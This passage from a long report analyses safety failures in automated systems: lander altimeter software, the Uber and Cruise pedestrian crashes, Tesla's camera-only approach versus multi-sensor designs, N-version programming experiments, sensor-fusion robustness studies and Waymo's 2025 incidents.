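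- The measurements should roughly follow the timeline calculated before the flight.

The first of these checks would have caught Schiaparelli's error and carries little risk, since no landscape can make a height negative. The second needs more care because it limits sudden changes, much like the filter on Hakuto-R, and a lander crossing a cliff can measure a real change of several kilometres. Engineers would have to set the limit for the terrain along the route.

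A lander that detects an impossible value still needs another way to land. Schiaparelli had the data for this. Its radar sent out four beams, and over flat ground the craft's tilt can be calculated from the four distances they measure. Aboudan and colleagues did this calculation after the flight and found a tilt of about 20 degrees at 14:46:28 and 5 degrees ten seconds later. The inquiry thought that the craft could potentially have landed this way even after the gyroscope error. That would have required a backup landing mode, which engineers would have had to test thoroughly because a backup can introduce a new fault, as Airbus's 1.2-second hold did.

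For the later rover mission, the investigators also suggested ignoring the gyroscopes while the parachute opens. They also wanted engineers to calculate the worst plausible conditions directly, so that safety would not depend on random simulations alone.

ispace promised changes to its software and a wider range of simulations, without naming particular checks. A terrain map on board could have resolved the conflict in the gating example. If the map shows a three-kilometre drop near the lander's estimated position, a jump of that size is probably real, and over a plain it is probably a fault. Hakuto-R also had a late sign of trouble, because its estimated height was zero and it had not touched anything. By then it may not have had enough fuel left to land from five kilometres up.

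### Landings in 2025 and 2026

Two landing failures in 2025 again involved altimeters, but this time the measurements were poor or late. ispace's second lander, Resilience, hit the Moon too fast in June because valid readings from its laser rangefinder arrived too late for it to brake. ispace (2025) traced the delay to the rangefinder's hardware and ruled out the guidance software. The company said its software fixes from the first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). In March, the American company Intuitive Machines' IM-2 lander ended up on its side. The company blamed altimeter interference and difficult lighting near the lunar south pole, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions*. There is no comparable case from 2026. Foust (2026), in *Dodging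 bullets and firing blanks*, reports that none of the four American robotic landers planned for the year had launched by late October and that China had postponed its Chang'e-7 mission. The article also cites a NASA schedule that gave January 2027 as the earliest date for Griffin-1, the one American lander that might still have flown in 2026.

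## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: self-driving cars that misread a pedestrian

Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R crashed with working altimeters because their software misinterpreted the measurements. A self-driving car has much more to interpret, since it must classify the objects around it, predict where each will go and choose a response. It usually relies on trained models for recognition and prediction, and on hand-written rules for much of the rest.

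On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either case. Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash. *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing note from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that Cruise has ceased operations.

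### Tempe: a label that kept changing

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system, which used a lidar (a laser scanner) on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before ten at night the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

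| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
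| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman about 107 metres away. Braking at the system's limit would have stopped the car in about 28 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software treated the pedestrian as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. Two positions half a second apart are enough to calculate a pedestrian's speed, but the software had only her latest one, so it treated her as stationary. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.2 metres in three seconds, about the width of a lane on that road.

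Another problem, besides the lost history, was that the software gave each object a goal based on its classification. When it classified the woman as a bicycle twice in a row, it had a short history again, but it still predicted that she would ride along the next lane, as cyclists usually do. It gave unknown objects no goal. It also gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

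The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and its rules discarded her history with each change. The combination was dangerous, and either a better classifier or better rules might have prevented the crash.

Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. These pedestrians were still an edge case, in Koopman's sense, for the software.

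### A delay to prevent false alarms

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system used this time to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path, while the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently.

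After the delay, the rules allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision completely. By then it was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph about 22 metres from the point of impact. If braking had begun at once under that limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

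False alarms were still a reasonable concern. Suppose a car's software assesses a million objects, ten of which are real emergencies, and it wrongly raises an alarm for one harmless object in 10,000. The car will brake hard unnecessarily about 100 times, compared with at most ten times for a real emergency. A one-second wait removes alarms caused by a brief misreading, much as Davis's voter waits a second before it rejects a channel. But a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that second, which leaves it less room to brake when the hazard is real.

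Unnecessary braking can cause crashes too. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars with human drivers. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers robotaxis that braked unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind, and lists eight collisions that may be related. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

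Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

### The factory brakes and the safety driver

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

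Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be too favourable, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was going slightly faster than the 43 mph Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed for. But even a much worse result would have been better than the actual impact at 39 mph. After the crash, Uber solved both compatibility problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority.

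That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and last looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

The operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been watching the road. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. But the problem went beyond her. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year. The operator in this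 crash had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Bainbridge expected people to do this kind of monitoring badly.

The one-second delay also depended on an operator who was already watching, because the system gave no alert when the delay began.

The data from the existing sensors were good enough, so more sensors would probably not have prevented this crash, though a thermal camera might have made the classification steadier. Uber replayed the data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when the classification changed and allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers knew in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual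 pedestrian.

### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

The Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light with nobody on board, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise (2024) released a technical review that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The review gives this sequence:

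| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
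| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started about half a second too late. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because by the review's estimate a driver needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to brake.

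However, the robotaxi had an earlier warning. It had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds, and one of its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. If it had braked then, it would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent says the robotaxi might still have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation.

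In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a collision in the next lane is a warning in itself, because nobody can predict where the victim will end up. Cruise's software checked whether the Nissan or the woman would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. A trained model predicted she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise.

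After the Nissan hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked for an unidentified object in the road. In *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, Abuelsamid (2024) says the system lacked object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. He recommends explicit rules to keep tracking an object after it disappears from view.

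Such rules need care. The Tempe software discarded a useful history, but software can also fail by relying on an outdated prediction over current sensor data. In March 2023 another Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of that April, the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section. The software predicted that the rear would follow the front, which it assumed was still moving forward, although the bus was slowing down. Cummings adds in IEEE Spectrum that the model rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly.

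### How the pull-over dragged her

After a collision, a Cruise robotaxi either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in November, says the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed. After the San Francisco collision, the car should have stayed where it was.

The uncertain classification did no harm at this stage, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. But the software got her position wrong. It located the point of contact on the car using tracking data from just before the impact, when most of her body was hidden from the lidars and only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact and chose the response for a less severe collision, which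 was to pull over into the outermost lane.

The robotaxi was already in that lane, so even this response should not have required it to move. But the map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the software didn't accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. A check meant for faults in the car itself ended the dragging. Her body was resisting the car's movement, so one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

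### A fallback made for ordinary collisions

Pulling over makes sense after two cars scrape each other. Cruise also had reason to prefer it because its robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking traffic. The industry calls the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

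Pulling over relies on the same tracking and map as any other driving maneuver. An unexpected collision is good evidence that the car's estimate of its surroundings is wrong, yet Cruise's software used that estimate to decide whether to move. Uber's delay had a similar weakness. It was safe if the alarm was false or the operator was watching, but in Tempe the alarm was real and the operator was not watching.

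Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Engineers are indeed unlikely to list this exact sequence in advance, but a safe fallback did not require them to. A rule that the car must not move after hitting a possible person until someone has located that person would have covered this case and many others that nobody has thought of.

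A car that waits may block the road, perhaps in front of an ambulance. Suppose one collision in 1,000 leaves a person under the car, and the robotaxi always waits one minute for remote staff to look. It then blocks a lane for about 17 hours for each dragging it prevents. That seems well worth it, and Koopman also recommends a brief wait. In San Francisco, the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi was already pulling over.

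Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had 950 cars with the software. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. The company changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying the company had not told the state about the dragging. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging themselves.

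Additional sensors would have done little to prevent the first impact, because the robotaxi had recorded the Nissan's collision and the software didn't treat it as a danger. They might have prevented the dragging. A camera or lidar low on the bumper could have shown that the woman was in front of the car, not beside it, but the software would still have had to interpret the image correctly, and it had already misinterpreted the side camera's view of her legs. A contact sensor under the floor might have been more useful, since it would only have had to register that something was there.

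## Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor: Tesla, Waymo and the experiments on diversity

The Uber and Cruise cars carried cameras, radar and lidar, yet each hit a pedestrian its sensors had detected. Companies disagree about whether several kinds of sensor are worth having. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, and the company puts its effort into the model that interprets the images. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses all three kinds. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, keeps all three but has fewer sensors, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous system.

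### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It doesn't measure distance, which the software has to infer from things like apparent size and movement. A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and an echo from an object 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. A radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo:

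frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × radar frequency / speed of light

For a 77-gigahertz car radar and an object closing at 20 metres per second, the shift is about 10,300 hertz.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, list common camera and lidar faults. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, compare cameras with radar. Together they give roughly this picture:

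| Sensor | Good at | Trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Signs, lane markings, traffic lights, recognising objects | Glare, darkness, fog, dust, mud on the lens, vibration |
| Lidar | Shapes and distances, by day or night | Fog, rain, airborne dust, mud on the cover; cannot see the colour of a traffic light |
| Radar | Distance and speed, even in darkness, glare, rain and fog | Gives only a sparse set of points, some of them false |

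Radar has particular trouble with stationary objects. When a car travels at 30 metres per second, a stopped truck, a road sign and an overhead bridge all approach it at that speed. Ordinary car radar also measures height poorly or not at all, so it has difficulty distinguishing these objects. If the software ignores their echoes, it may fail to detect the truck, but if it responds to them, the car may brake for the bridge.

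### The case for cameras alone

In April 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked which sensor to believe when radar and vision disagree. He chose vision, which he said was much more precise. That June, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described cases from the company's own cars. When a car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost track of it and found it again. Near a bridge, the radar detected a stationary object but not its height, so the car could slow down for no reason.

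A made-up example shows why a second sensor can do harm. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and causes one needless stop every 10,000 miles, while the radar is ten times worse on both counts. If their errors are independent, the car has these options:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless stops per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Use the camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
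| Brake only if both do | 1 in 91 | Almost none |

Either way of combining the two makes one kind of error about 11 times as common as it is with the camera alone. This is the best argument for Tesla's choice, and it doesn't depend on cameras being perfect. Tesla also argues that a carmaker has to buy, calibrate, maintain and write software for every extra sensor, which takes up engineering time that could go into improving the vision model. Musk adds that people drive by sight and that roads are built for them.

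The argument is weaker if the second sensor is good, and Musk seems to have accepted this. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article relaying Electrek's reporting, says he wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. The example also assumes that the car always follows the same rule, but it could rely more on radar when the sun is shining into the camera.

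### The case for several kinds

Jack Weast of Intel argues the opposite in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020). He proposes two separate channels, one of which should be able to drive the car safely with cameras alone, and the other with radar and lidar alone. A single program designed to use cameras, radar and lidar together may fail when it loses any of them, so the car would have three kinds of sensor but no real backup.

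Using two sensing channels is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Weast wants no more than one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

The design would also be much easier to test. A hundred cars can accumulate 10,000 hours by driving 100 hours each, although a reliable estimate would require several times that. The same cars would have to drive day and night for more than 11 years to accumulate ten million hours. But the short test measures only how often each channel fails, so a developer who relies on it has to assume that the failures are independent.

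Weast treats needless braking as mainly a comfort problem, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. The rear-end collisions with robotaxis showed that drivers often don't, so he gives too little weight to this error, which worries Tesla most.

### Tesla's record without radar

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. It temporarily limited its lane-keeping system to 75 mph on cars without radar and required a longer following distance.

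In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars, many of which had left the factory without radar. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation, but received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Tesla had issued software updates to address the problem in early 2022.

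Both sides can cite this outcome. Tesla's cars now draw few complaints about needless braking, though they do not use radar. But the problem also occurred in cars that had no radar, so disagreement between radar and cameras cannot have been its only cause. Complaints are also a rough measure, because owners may stop reporting something they have got used to.

The other, more serious investigation of Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. When Tesla switched to cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave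 no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company also announced a way of reading the camera's raw light counts, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

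On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically comes before a recall. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which it requested everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, according to 快科技. By early December 2026 NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case.

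NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can't see and fails to warn the driver in time. The agency has not said that removing radar caused the crashes. A company could try to correct such a defect with better software and the same cameras. But a car with radar has a second way to detect the problem, because the radar may still pick up a vehicle that has disappeared from the camera's view.

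### Why crash rates do not settle it

Waymo's good safety record does not settle whether several kinds of sensor are better than cameras alone, because its robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel in areas the company has chosen and mapped, while Tesla's FSD drives almost anywhere with a human ready to take over. To use invented numbers, suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 in 100, so that it crashes once in a million miles. A driverless car, with nobody to catch its mistakes, would have to make 100 times fewer of them to have the same crash rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows what share of FSD's mistakes drivers really catch.

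The records also differ. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal crash records.

Even with perfect records, comparing Waymo and Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of their sensors, because the companies also have different software, training data, maps, cars and remote staff. A fair test would change only the sensors or the quality of their data. Nobody has published such a test on public roads, but researchers have done it with recorded data and in simulation. An older experiment tested the assumption behind Weast's multiplication.

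### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run together, and a voter compares their outputs. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority should nearly always be right. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

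Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

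The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But they often failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. The students hadn't copied one another, but some had mishandled the same difficult geometry, such as the angle formed by three points on a straight line. Some coincident failures came from mistakes that looked quite different in the code.

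Diversity still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. For three versions picked at random, the table implies that two or more would be wrong on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one, so someone who relied on the multiplication would have expected a system more than 30 times as reliable as the real one.

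Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed their method. They argued that its development rules and testing were not rigorous enough, and that more experienced programmers under stricter rules would have shared fewer mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the Los Angeles experiments had also used students, and that their own experiment had tested only whether failures were independent, not whether N-version programming was worthwhile.

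The reply is convincing on that narrower point, because one well-run experiment is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independence. But the experiment can't show how strongly failures would be related in programs written by professional teams, and the factor of ten applies only to the programs it tested.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how this can happen without any contact between the teams. An input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. The same reasoning applies to Weast's two channels. Suppose each still fails once in 10,000 hours, but only in the worst 1% of hours, such as those with heavy snow. Within those hours, each fails once in 100 hours, so both fail together once in 10,000. Overall, that is one double failure in a million hours instead of one in 100 million, and the design misses Weast's target by a factor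 of ten.

### Corrupting one sensor at a time

Cameras and radar use different physics, so their failures may overlap less than those of 27 programs written from one specification, but the software that combines their data can cancel this benefit. Zhou and colleagues tested five published models that fuse camera and radar data. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate the distance to everything in the picture.

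The researchers used recordings from real drives. In some runs they blurred or distorted the front camera's images and left the radar data alone. In others they kept the images and gave the radar points wrong distances, deleted some points or added false ones. The detection score below is mean average precision, which rises when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. These are the effects at the strongest settings:

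| Corruption | Detection score, RADIANT | Detection score, CRN | Depth error in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images blurred vertically | 25% lower | 25% lower | 2.2 to 5.1 times normal |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4% lower | 8% lower | 1.1 to 1.2 times normal |
| 70% of radar points missing | 3% lower | 3% lower | Up to 4% higher |
| False radar points added (50%) | 2% lower | 7% lower | Up to 2% higher |

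The models seem robust against bad radar data, but mostly because they make little use of radar. A camera image covers the whole scene, while radar supplies only scattered points, so detection models usually look for possible objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one of them. This discards false radar points, which match nothing, but it also discards a correct echo from a car that the blurred camera has missed. Hakuto-R's software discarded its altimeter's correct reading in much the same way.

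Even the mildest vertical blur lowered RADIANT's score by 20%. So a car using such a model could carry radar and still have most of the weaknesses of a car without it.

Cameras with lidar can do better when only one of the two has a problem. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, tested detectors whose sensors still worked but delivered degraded data. They also trained small add-ons that correct the data inside the detector just before fusion, without changing the detector itself. One detector, Focals Conv-F, had these scores for finding cars, on a scale from 0 to 100:

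| Condition | Original detector | With the add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Noise in the camera | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Noise in the lidar | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |

Noise in one sensor lowered the score by less than five points. The simulated weather degraded both sensors and lowered it by 41 to 51 points. The severity of the noise and the weather aren't directly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if hard conditions impair both sensors. The repair recovered much of the loss, but the score was still far below the clean score.

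But bad weather does not have to be this damaging. RoboFusion, a detector that other researchers designed for such conditions, has published scores of about 85 or 86 in the same three kinds of weather. Thai and colleagues treat those scores only as context because they come from a different evaluation. Still, the scores suggest that much of the loss comes from the software rather than a lack of information in the sensor data.

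### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

Instead of fixing each sensor's precision in advance, Tao and colleagues estimate its reliability from the current data, separately for each part of the picture. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the car should ignore that corner and keep using the rest. Their system for a camera and a lidar works like this:

1. During training, software adds faults to clean camera images and lidar scans. It records the damage to each small area as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (destroyed).
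2. A model for each sensor learns to interpret the scene and to attach an uncertainty to each area. In most cases the target is the uncertainty for the clean data multiplied by e^(3 × damage). This is about 4.5 times normal for half-damaged areas and 20 times for destroyed ones.
3. The system multiplies the information from each area by e^(−k × uncertainty), where k is a number it learns. If k were 0.1, an area with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, and one with an uncertainty of 20 would keep 14%.
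4. It also divides its trust between the two sensors. For this it looks at the better parts of each sensor's data, so a few bad areas don't condemn the whole sensor. Each sensor gets at least 15% of the trust, in case it still has something useful.
5. The planner combines what is left and chooses a path. A separate output gives the uncertainty of the whole path, which could trigger a fallback.

The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator on 36 routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 45. They compared their system with one that gives both sensors fixed equal weights, and with TransFuser, an established model that learns how to combine the two but doesn't estimate whether either is damaged:

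| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Reliability weighting helped most when both sensors were damaged, presumably because each still had some good areas. The equal-weights result also gives Tesla's objection some support. A car that drove on a damaged camera alone scored 18.4, while one that averaged the same camera with an undamaged lidar scored 14.7. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but adding an undamaged sensor should have raised the score a lot.

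A score in the low 40s is still poor driving. The car completed about 91% of its route with a damaged camera, but its violations cut the score roughly in half. The tests used the same kinds of fault as the training, though on new routes and sometimes at greater severity. When the colours of the camera image shifted, the estimated uncertainty hardly changed. When the camera went completely dark, its share of the trust fell by only 0.11, compared with 0.47 for a lidar that failed completely, so even this system seems to favour the camera, although step 3 suppresses the dark image separately. All the results come from simulation, and real mud or snow may affect the sensor data differently.

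A trained model produces the reliability estimate, and it can be confidently wrong about a fault that was not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the sensors with each other. If they disagree, the software could check which one differs from what it had predicted a moment earlier. They have not tested this, and the prediction itself may be wrong, as it was on Schiaparelli.

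### When a second kind of sensor helps

A second kind of sensor helps most in conditions that blind only the first. Radar works well alongside a camera in glare or dust, and lidar does at night. Snow or thick fog can degrade cameras and lidar together, so a second lidar would add little. Adding another kind of sensor does not correct a wrong prediction, such as the prediction in Tempe that the pedestrian would stand still.

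If one sensor fails, the car must also be able to drive with the others. Weast explicitly asks for this, and it is hard to achieve. In the simulations by Tao and colleagues, a car with only lidar often ran red lights because it could not see their colour. Radar and lidar may therefore be enough to slow down and stop behind the car ahead, but not to finish the trip. Stopping this way is enough for many failures, and a backup that can do it is much easier to build than a second system that can do all the driving.

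Radar might have prevented some of the nine Tesla crashes, since it measures distance and speed well and glare hardly affects it. But this would have worked only if the software had taken a radar echo into account when the camera showed an empty road. Software built like the detection models that Zhou and colleagues tested would probably have ignored the echo.

Removing one of two conflicting sensors doesn't make the other correct, and it takes away a sign that something is wrong. Tesla is right that the conflict doesn't reveal which sensor is at fault, but a car that can't resolve it can still slow down and alert its driver. This will cause some false alarms, and their number depends on how often the sensors disagree on an ordinary day. A good radar is therefore probably worth having in a car with good cameras, but a poor one may not be.

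## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: a blackout, floods, school buses and closed freeways

Waymo's robotaxis carry the cameras, lidar and radar that Tesla's critics ask for. Waymo does not mention a faulty sensor in its recall reports on school buses, floods and freeway work zones. Its cars usually detected what was in front of them but responded wrongly. Because they all run the same software, several often made the same mistake within a day.

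Shared software can concentrate errors in one place, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten vehicles drive past each of 100 confusing work zones. If every human driver has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane, about ten will do so, mostly in different zones. If the vehicles share one program that misreads one zone in 100, about ten will still enter a closed lane, but all in the same zone. The average is no worse, but the workers in that zone face one car after another. This is a common-cause failure among cars rather than sensors. However, one correction to the shared software fixes every car.

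### The blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its roughly 1,000 robotaxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

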